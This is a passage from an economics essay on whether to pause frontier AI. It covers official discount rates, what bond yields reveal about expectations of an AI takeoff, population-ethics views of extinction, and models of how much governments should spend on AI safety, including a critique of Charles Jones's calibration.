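OMB rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 circular, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* traces the change to an executive order by President Trump on deregulation. Agencies therefore use discount rates of 3% and 7% again. A dollar received in 40 years is worth 45 cents today at 2%, 31 cents at 3% and 7 cents at 7%.

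None of these rates would suit an economy with explosive growth. Even under the 2023 method, one year of 46% real yields would raise the 30-year average by only about 1.5 points.

Britain cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the 2026 Budget, the University of York (2026) reports. The old rate had stood for more than 20 years. It comprised 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth with a γ of 1, and 1% for what HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* calls catastrophic risk. Ministers also accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised a review every five years.

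Including an allowance for catastrophe in the discount rate can hide the benefit of a pause. HM Treasury explained that a high allowance implies consuming more in the near term because of possible future shocks. This makes sense for a bridge, which doesn't affect the risk of catastrophe and would be useless if everyone died. But a pause is meant to reduce that risk. Suppose AI creates a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which a pause would remove for good, and ρ is also 1%. A stream of welfare worth 1 a year is worth 50 with the risk and 100 without it. An official who keeps the 1% allowance in both cases will get 50 each time and conclude that the pause has no benefit.

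Freeman and Groom object that the old allowance mixed existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They recommend keeping the 1% but treating it as a premium for the risk that a project's benefits come mostly when the economy is doing well and people need them least. They recommend a rate of only 1.5% for what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics, because its benefits come when people are poorest.

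Preventing an AI disaster that left survivors destitute would fit that category. Preventing extinction fits less well, since the people it saves might be very rich. The planner can count their lives directly, so lowering the discount rate on money would be a crude way to value them.

For projects that transform the economy, Freeman and Groom recommend abandoning standard discount rates and analyzing welfare explicitly, partly because such projects "may even affect the growth rate of the economy itself." A pause in frontier AI is surely such a project. The Ramsey rule is used to value a small transfer along a growth path that is already fixed, but a planner deciding whether to pause is choosing between paths. The planner should therefore compare the utility of each path.

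An analyst who assumes explosive growth from AI but discounts at an ordinary official rate makes a pause look far too expensive. In the earlier example, the one-year pause lowered consumption in year ten by more than five times today's annual level. Discounted at 3%, that loss is equal to almost four years of today's consumption. The true welfare loss is about one sixtieth of the discounted figure.

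### What bond markets show

Investors would have less reason to save if they expected explosive growth, or if they didn't expect to live to spend the money. Borrowers would then have to offer them high interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), sets the argument within standard asset-pricing theory. It also compares countries and finds that real interest rates tend to be higher where growth is faster, or where people expect it to be.

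Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. This matters if AI mainly brings new kinds of goods. In Trammell's model, the discount rate is ρ + γ(g − n), where n is the growth rate of the range of goods. If consumption grows by 30% and the range of goods by 20%, the discount rate with ρ = 1% and γ = 1.5 is 16% instead of 46%. Low interest rates would then be somewhat weaker evidence against a takeoff, and a dollar of later consumption would be worth more than the simple rule implies.

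Competition for wealth could push rates the other way. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI takes over work and that each household's share of the AI labor depends on its wealth when the AI arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the AI exists, compared with about 3% without this competition. After the takeoff, with 30% growth, they settle near 35%.

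Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, tested whether US Treasury yields rose around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, as they should have if the new models made investors expect a takeoff. Yields instead fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average across 15 releases, and were still lower 15 trading days later. In a simple model with CRRA utility, this means the average release lowered investors' expected growth by 0.132/γ percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance they gave to extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.132 percentage points, or did some of each.

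Fifteen events in two years is a small sample, and other news moves bond yields too. Andrews and Farboodi's results are statistically significant only for longer bonds, and only on the assumption that release dates are as good as random. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added releases of models that anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields moved the opposite way after those releases, so the overall effect of AI news may be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's results suggested. Björkegren's result makes it hard to believe that investors were steadily losing faith in AI as models improved.

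Bond yields in 2026 give little sign that investors expect an imminent takeoff. In June, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over 30, according to Freeman and Groom. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1.5, a 50% chance that 30% growth was about to begin would add 6.8 percentage points to the ten-year yield. A 10% chance would add about one point to the ten-year yield and only a third of a point to the 30-year yield, which other influences could easily hide. Low yields are therefore good evidence that bond investors don't think a takeoff is likely soon, but they do little to show that investors rule it out.

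American yields were higher in the autumn. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.29% at the end of September and 4.94% a month later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). Both figures include compensation for expected inflation. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* attributes the rise in expected interest rates since August to stronger economic activity and the borrowing that goes with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase. AI investment may explain some of the stronger activity, but borrowing to build data centers can raise interest rates even if no one expects 30% growth.

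Even a large rise in real yields would help only a little in deciding whether to pause AI. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, investors who expect extinction and investors who expect unlimited abundance value a bond the same way, because they will have no use for the money in either case.

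## Whether future generations are counted

The pure rate of time preference, ρ, sets how much weight later welfare gets, but not whose welfare counts. A planner could give future welfare full weight and still count only people alive today. Without great medical advances, nearly all of them will be dead by 2150, so this planner gives welfare in that year almost no weight. A planner who counts everyone and discounts at 1% a year gives it 29% of the weight of welfare today.

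The effective discount rate in Jones's model, ρ − b + m, reflects both how much the planner discounts the future and whether the planner counts future generations. A planner who counts only existing people would leave out the birth rate, b.

### Whether later welfare should count for less

Frank Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, and blamed the habit on weak imagination. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit imagined a 21-year-old who must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Discounting could justify this, since at 1% a year a death 2,000 years from now counts for about one 500-millionth of a death today. Cowen and Parfit accepted that a later benefit might never arrive, or might go to people who are already rich. They argued that planners should account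 for these possibilities directly, because neither depends on the date itself.

Nicholas Stern agreed. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, he set ρ at 0.1% a year, and only to allow for the possibility that humanity would die out. William Nordhaus replied with an example. Suppose that climate change will reduce consumption by 0.1% from about 200 years from now onward, forever. With Stern's ρ and logarithmic utility, the loss of utility in today's terms is

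0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 200)/0.001 = 0.82,

and people should give up 56% of a year's consumption to prevent it. With ρ at 1.5%, which Nordhaus used, they should give up only 0.3%. He chose that rate so that his model would match the returns people earn on investments. Those returns depend on the choices of people alive now, though, and nobody born in 2200 has had any say in them.

Kenneth Arrow had a better objection in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). If investment earns a constant return r and growth has no other source, the Ramsey rule implies that society should save this share of its income:

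(1 − ρ/r)/γ.

With γ = 1.5 and no discounting (ρ = 0), people should save two-thirds of their income. Arrow thought it reasonable in itself to treat generations equally, but wrong to demand so much saving from any one of them. A small ρ hardly reduces that demand, since people should still save 53% of their income when ρ is 1% and investment earns 5%. Also, Arrow objected to the size of the sacrifice, which a planner can limit without giving later deaths less weight.

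The fall in extinction risk needed to justify a pause depends on ρ, the rate of pure time preference. If the population is stable and everyone counts, including future generations, a year's delay loses at most 0.1% of the value of the AI future at Stern's rate, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points would be enough. At Nordhaus's rate, the fall might need to be 1.5 percentage points.

### Extinction risk as a discount rate

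Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year amounts to a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. With no other discounting, humanity's expected future is 1 divided by the yearly hazard, or 1,000 years. But better defenses against disease, or settlements on other planets, could make the hazard much lower. Suppose there is an even chance that the hazard is 0.1% forever or 0.0001% forever. The expected future is 1,000 years in the first case and a million in the second, for an average of about 500,000. A planner who averaged the two hazards first would get only about 2,000 years.

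The planner must exclude from the discount rate any risk that a pause would change, as with the British allowance for catastrophe. Suppose other threats pose an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and a pause reduces the one-time risk from AI from 10% to 9%. The planner can discount by 0.1% a year for the other threats, which makes the future worth 1,000 years, and then multiply by the chance of surviving AI. The pause then adds 1% of 1,000 years, or ten years. If the other threats posed a risk of 1% a year, the future would be worth 100 years and the pause would add only one.

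### Astronomical waste

The stakes are far larger if humanity could last for billions of years and settle other star systems, as Bostrom (2003) supposed in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds.

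This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause delays of only years or decades. A delay loses a tiny part of the future, and extinction loses all of it. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion. (Existential risk includes disasters that permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone.)

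This result depends on the fraction of the future that each year of delay loses. The number of stars doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies the loss from a delay and the loss from extinction equally. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite an estimate by Toby Ord that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of it permanently out of reach each year. At that rate, losing 1% would take 50 million years.

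Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could hold with some discounting of the future, but a constant discount rate would have to be extremely low. At 1% a year, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay, compared with 10 million years without discounting, however many people the future contains. At Stern's rate of 0.1%, it justifies ten years.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that this reasoning fits asteroids better than AI. An asteroid could leave Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilization and might spread through space. Human extinction would then be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, without leaving the universe empty of intelligent life.

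Whether this defeats the argument depends on how good the AI civilization would be. If it had no conscious minds, most versions of the total view would give it no value. Barnett thinks sufficiently sophisticated AI systems would matter morally. But even if their future were 90% as good as a human one, extinction would still lose 10% of the value of a billion-year future, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would still be worth a million years of delay. The stakes would stop being astronomical only if the AI future were almost exactly as good as the human one, or better.

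His other, stronger objection is that a delay may only postpone a transition to a world run by AI, and that nobody can predict the transition's effects over billions of years. On the total view, most of a pause's value comes from permanently changing humanity's prospects, so a planner who doubts that a pause can do this should value it much less.

### Counting only people who exist

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes further-loss views of extinction from equivalence views. On a further-loss view, extinction is bad partly because it prevents future lives or other future goods. On an equivalence view, it is only as bad as the way it happens, including the deaths of the people alive at the time. (There are also pro-extinctionist views, on which it would be better if humanity no longer existed.) The total view usually implies a further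 loss, whereas a planner who counts only existing people finds no such loss.

In 2003 Bostrom had already considered what such a planner should do. Extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, which he thought comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If far more advanced technology arrived soon enough, some of those people might live to benefit from it, so speed would matter as well as safety. His 2026 paper develops this case. He had also planned to analyze the interests of future generations, but left that for later work, which he said "might never get done."

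If an immediate launch would save all of the roughly 62 million people who die each year, a one-year pause has to reduce extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as die because of the delay. Barnett's judgments fit this rate. He would accept a year's delay for a ten-point cut in risk, which saves 800 million lives on average, but reject a decade's delay for a one-point cut, which saves 80 million lives and loses about 620 million. A planner who held the total view and did not discount would accept both delays.

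A strict person-affecting view can count future people who will be born whether or not there is a pause, but few people in later generations meet that condition. A pause would change people's careers, whom they meet and when they have children. Within a few generations, almost everyone alive would be a different person from those who would have lived otherwise. Hardly anyone born later could then complain that the pause, or the decision not to pause, had made them worse off. The view therefore gives later generations almost no weight, even when a choice leaves them much poorer.

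Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that he and other living people care about future generations, and that the 2026 calculations ignore this. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people can have such preferences. If living people would pay to protect later generations, even a calculation limited to the living should include the amount they would pay.

### When less discounting means accepting more risk

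Jones finds that a planner who cares more about the future should accept less risk of losing it if AI brings only wealth, but more if AI also halves mortality. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% cuts the highest acceptable extinction risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%.

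Suppose the birth rate is 1%, equal to mortality without AI, so the population is stable. The change then amounts to lowering ρ from 2% to 0.55%. Total welfare without AI is

7/0.0055 − 1/0.0255 = 1,234.

With AI, mortality falls to 0.5% and the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. That growth nearly cancels the discounting, leaving an effective discount rate of 0.05%. Total welfare is 7/0.0005 = 14,000, and the cutoff is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91%. Half of the 14,000 comes from more than 1,386 years in the future, when the population would be over a thousand times its present size.

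Jones's example with a fixed number of births, where the limit is 50%, supports the direction of this result but not its size. The table uses his main model with fixed births, so the population rises toward twice its present level instead of growing forever. The last column shows the cutoff for a planner who counts only people alive at the launch.

| ρ | Same mortality | Half the mortality, births grow with population | Half the mortality, fixed births | Half the mortality, existing people only |
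|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 30% | 23% | 24% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 91% | 34% | 36% |
| Close to zero | Close to 0% | Close to 100% | 50% | 52% |

If births are fixed, counting future generations hardly changes the cutoff, which is the highest extinction risk at which launching AI is better than giving it up forever. Never launching would deny longer lives to every later generation as well, but those generations would still get them after a pause. Even in the case with the 91% cutoff, delaying the launch by a year reduces total welfare by only about 0.5%. A planner who would accept a 91% risk rather than give up AI forever would therefore still wait a year to cut the risk by half a percentage point.

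### Average and critical-level views

On the total view, a large enough population with lives barely worth living counts for more than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this well-known problem the Repugnant Conclusion. In the units of Jones's model, 701 people with a yearly utility of 0.01 count for more than one person with the maximum of 7.

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed an alternative in which a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds a critical level. If that level is 3 a year, another year of life at today's American average adds 3 instead of 6, and losing later generations to extinction is half as great a loss. At a critical level of 6, keeping humanity going at that standard of living would add no value.

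A critical level can also raise the acceptable risk. Suppose AI would raise everyone's yearly utility from 6 to 7, and consider only later generations. With a critical level of zero, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With a critical level of 5, AI doubles the value of each year from 1 to 2, so the highest acceptable risk is 50%.

Another possibility is to maximize the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far with an average welfare of 2, and that future people would average 6. If 100 billion more people lived, the overall average would rise to 4, and if a trillion more lived, it would rise to about 5.6. No number of future people could raise it above 6, so the loss from extinction has a limit. If future people were going to be worse off than past ones, extinction would leave the average higher than survival would.

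Alexandrie and Eden cite work by Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas showing that average views have much the same implications as additive ones when a choice leaves a large enough population unaffected. The average welfare of those people then works like a critical level. If the future lasted billions of years, past humans would be too few for this result to hold.

Both alternatives have a drawback at least as strange as the Repugnant Conclusion. With a critical level of 3, the planner would rather add one person with a life worse than death, at a welfare of −1, than five people with a welfare of 2. Adding the one person lowers the total by 4, while adding the five lowers it by 5.

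### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view for the sake of argument, but use economic models of fertility to question whether the population would recover.

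In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, the population eventually recovers from a catastrophe. Survivors have more land each, so they become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. But if social norms determine family size, a catastrophe that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh having children against consumption. A shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children. With standard values for this model, Alexandrie and Eden find that any catastrophe short of extinction that kills more than about 13% of people reduces the long-run population by a larger share than it kills.

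They also imagine a nuclear war that destroys half the population and half the capital. Wages stay the same, so economic models generally imply that survivors have no reason to change the size of their families and that the loss is permanent.

The same reasoning makes saving an ordinary life look extraordinarily valuable. Alexandrie and Eden consider spending $5,000 on bed nets, enough to save a life from malaria, and $40,000 on capital to keep wages from falling. If the effect on population lasts and 10²⁴ people are still to be born, every $100 spent this way adds 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, about 1,000 times a published estimate for spending on biosecurity. They warn against taking the number literally, and it depends on one model of fertility holding forever. They also note that AI could itself bring back Malthusian limits if machines multiplied until energy or land ran short.

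Even so, their argument affects how a planner with a total view should value a pause. Most people who would die because a pause delayed cures are past having children, so their deaths would barely change the size of later generations. An AI disaster that killed a third of humanity might permanently change that size. If a pause also makes such disasters less likely, the planner should count that benefit alongside the lower risk of extinction.

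### Sacrifices a government could ask for

If extinction would destroy an enormous and valuable future, even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley say a government that acted on this belief could pay researchers large salaries to leave dangerous fields, and build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It could cut pensions and medical care to pay for these programs. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people of new cures. They argue that most citizens would stop supporting such a government, so no democracy could maintain these policies.

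This doesn't show that the total view is false, and Shulman and Thornley don't claim that it does. They would have governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while people who care about the distant future try to persuade others to pay more to protect it. They expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as policy based on the total view would, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further ones achieve less. For example, suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if another measure has already halved the other chance.

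Their argument is less convincing for a long pause. Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce extinction risk by five percentage points. A planner who counts only the living would refuse, because the reduction would have to be about eight points to make up for the people who die in the meantime. A planner who holds the total view and doesn't discount would accept. The choice between these views could therefore decide whether society takes on the extra five points of extinction risk.

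## How much a government should spend to lower the risk

The cost-benefit analysis that Shulman and Thornley recommend implies that a government should raise its AI safety budget until another dollar of safety work is worth only a dollar to the people it protects. In his 2025 paper on spending, Jones calculated this budget for the United States as several percent of GDP. His rule is sound, but his estimate depends on how much risk a dollar removes, which nobody has measured, and on an accounting step that makes safety look about ten times cheaper than it is.

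### The spending rule

In Jones's model, AI may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. A person spends x on reducing the danger and consumes the rest of their income, c. Spending lowers the extinction risk, δ(x). If V is the discounted utility of the life that remains after the danger has passed, the person should choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V.

Another dollar of spending costs u′(c) today and adds V times the fall in risk. At the best budget the two are equal:

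u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns the left side into x/c, the ratio of safety spending to consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this ratio is s/(1 − s), and

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V/(u′(c) × c).

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last factor is the value of remaining life, which Jones puts at 180 years of consumption. For a rough lower estimate, he uses an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. An η of 0.01 is pessimistic, since doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to 0.993%. The recommended spending is still substantial because people value their lives so highly, even though the rule gives no weight to future generations.

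### Jones's calibration and results

For his full results, Jones lets effectiveness vary with the budget. He assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which no amount of money can remove more than half. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If society spends a share s of its income every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

δ = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s).

With γ = 2, and with remaining life worth about 122 years of consumption after an allowance for the ten-year wait, his best budget solves

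1/(1 − s)² = 4.2 × 0.5^(10s).

The left side is the loss from giving up a little more consumption, which rises as people consume less. The right side is the value of the extra safety, which falls as the easiest ways to reduce risk run out. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8%.

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
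| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Counting the future generation in the last row triples V, because that generation is as large as today's population and each of its members has twice as much life ahead as a 40-year-old.

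Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar costs more than it returns. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were five times smaller, or money five times less effective, it would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

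Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The risk ranged between 0 and 2%, the removable share between 0 and 100%, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. Jones also varied the effectiveness of spending and the number of years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

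### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

These budgets are too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of consumption if a life is worth 122 years of consumption. Jones's figure for removing all the removable risk is 0.6 years of GDP.

The mismatch arises because the equation counts the safety from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Counting the cost of all ten years multiplies the left side by ten. The first dollar then returns 42 cents, and the best budget in the baseline case is zero. A simpler check gives the same answer. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline case. That reduction is worth about 0.3 years of consumption, so it does not justify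 giving up a whole year's income.

Jones's baseline supports heavy spending if the risk is 5% or 10%, the median estimates of surveyed AI researchers, but not if it is 1%. The value of safety spending is proportional to the initial risk, so Jones's 15.8% of GDP is right for a 10% risk and 8.3% is right for a 5% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. Counting a future generation would justify spending 2.7% of GDP at a 1% risk, instead of 29.5%. In his simulations, some spending is justified in only about one case in six when risks range up to 2%, and in about half when they range up to 10%.

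### What a dollar has to buy

All this assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk, which is a guess. Gan points out in a paper on risk ceilings that nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and Jones tries a wide range of values for the same reason.

Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on lowering the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $310 billion is worthwhile if it saves an average of at least 31,000 of 340 million Americans. To do that, it must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $310 billion lowers the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points.

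Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend this estimate, they imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and argue that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

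Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley use a low value of a statistical life, $7 million, so the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, a statistical life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

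At their rate, $310 billion would lower the risk by about 0.08 points, more than 20 times as much as on Jones's curve. The gap may be partly because most of their budget goes to pandemics, for which governments can buy protective equipment, vaccine prototypes and a network to detect new diseases in wastewater. They allot at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On their most cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000.

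The shape of the curve matters as much as its height. On Jones's curve, the second $310 billion is almost as useful as the first. In his rough rule with η fixed at 0.01, each doubling of the budget has the same proportional effect, so the first few billion dollars account for most of the reduction in risk. The optimal budget under the rough rule is then 1.8% of one year's GDP in total, or about $56 billion a year for a decade, while under the baseline curve it is zero once the full cost is included. Researchers usually try their most promising ideas first, so the truth is probably closer to the rough rule, at least for small budgets.

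### What is spent now

Actual spending is a tiny fraction of any of these figures. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists about $540 million for 2025 and expects about $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of this comes from one organization, Coefficient Giving. Many of the bulletin's entries are best guesses, and it may count some grants twice. Its figures may also differ from the 2024 estimate because the two sources count different things.

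Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is over 500 times the bulletin's total for the same year.

These totals omit most of what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's figure that safety research used about 6% of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years.

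Another billion dollars would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by 1 in 3.4 million. If the risk is 1%, that is a reduction of one part in 34,000, which the best unfunded project could surely achieve. Even someone who doubts that hundreds of billions would be well spent therefore has good reason to support multiplying today's budgets.

### Covid and asteroids

Jones took the idea for his paper from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice seems reasonable. Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier estimated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

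He grants that the comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was relatively short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Staying at home also prevented only some of the deaths, so dividing the lost output by the whole mortality risk doesn't give the price people paid for safety.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. Preventing extinction, by contrast, protects everyone, including countries that contribute nothing. She considers asteroid defense a closer parallel. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion for a 0.0012 percentage point reduction in the chance of its population being wiped out over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's figure for the same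 horizon. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's top priority. Chevalier suggests that people may struggle to judge whether spending on very unlikely disasters is adequate, which would make the low asteroid defense budget a poor guide to what they would pay if they understood the risk. Governments can spend much more on other global threats. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts American spending on climate change at roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

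### Buying safety with time

Most of the 4% that Americans gave up during Covid was output they didn't produce. This makes the pandemic a better parallel for a pause than for a research budget. A pause would also sacrifice output to lower a risk, and it would delay cures. Jones's slides list slowing down to invest in safety research as one possible strategy. Lashkari doubts that a government can decide on a pause and a research budget separately, because most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it develops.

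Suppose that a one-year pause costs 2% of a year's GDP, or $620 billion, and delays no cures. At $10 million a life, it has to lower the risk by about 0.018 percentage points to be worthwhile. To be better than spending the same $620 billion directly on safety, it also has to lower the risk by more than about 0.16 percentage points at Shulman and Thornley's rate, or 0.007 at Jones's. A pause is therefore more attractive if direct spending does less to lower the risk.

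Spending does little to lower the risk when there is little time for safety work. Only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so $310 billion would be about $280 million per person. A government could attract more people, but they would need time to train, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

More computing power helps, with diminishing returns. In Gan's model of a laboratory, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers learn from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power for safety. With k times the usual amount, knowledge therefore grows at

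½ + ½√k

times its usual rate. Doubling the computing power raises the rate by only a fifth. Doubling the rate takes nine times as much, or 45% of everything the laboratory has. Working for twice as long produces the same knowledge with no increase in the share. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, but they show how a pause could be cheaper than a larger budget even when both pay for the same research.

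Spending directly on safety is better than slowing AI progress when delay would sacrifice large benefits. Gan compares two ways to give safety research more computing power: taking it from customers, or taking it from capability research, which slows progress. Each unit taken from capability research removes 25% more danger, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each new model arrives. But it also delays the better services that finished AI would provide. If customers could use all the computing power that capability research no longer needs once that AI exists, taking computing power from customers now removes about a third more danger per unit of service lost than slowing progress does. If they could use none of it, slowing progress removes more. In Gan's main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.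 Slowing capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

Safety research also has to be productive enough to make the extra time useful. If it were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing progress would reduce the risk less than taking computing power from customers would, because people would be exposed to existing systems for longer while learning little.

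The value of a pause also depends on what companies do during it. The simplest version proposed by the AI Futures Project would make them use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for safety experiments. The project would prefer to reserve some for safety, but warns that regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. In Gan's model, if a laboratory moved all its computing power for capability research to safety during a pause, safety's share would rise from 5% to 55% and knowledge would grow about 2.2 times as fast as usual. A safety budget and a pause can therefore each make the other more valuable.

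Rivals can undo the benefits of a pause more easily than those of safety research. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains its own AI, other countries may take more risks to gain the economic benefits. Safety research doesn't require anyone to give up a lead, and other countries can use the results. Jones sees a similar problem among companies, each of which may think it is safer than its competitors and should therefore keep racing. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research. The tax would also make capability research more expensive, so it could slow progress a little.

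## How long to wait for safer AI

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence at a 97% risk of extinction is about as good as never launching it. That comparison doesn't justify launching at 97%, or even at 50%, if a few years of safety work would bring the risk down to 10%. How long to wait depends on how fast the risk falls and what people lose in the meantime.

### When another year stops being worthwhile

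In 2021 Damon Binder published a very simple model of how long to wait before launching a superintelligence, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly hazard λ from threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A superintelligence that shares human aims would end those threats permanently, and one that doesn't would kill everyone. The yearly hazard is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as humanity waits, while the danger of the launch is a transition risk, which humanity faces only once. Binder's planner wants only to maximize the chance of surviving both.

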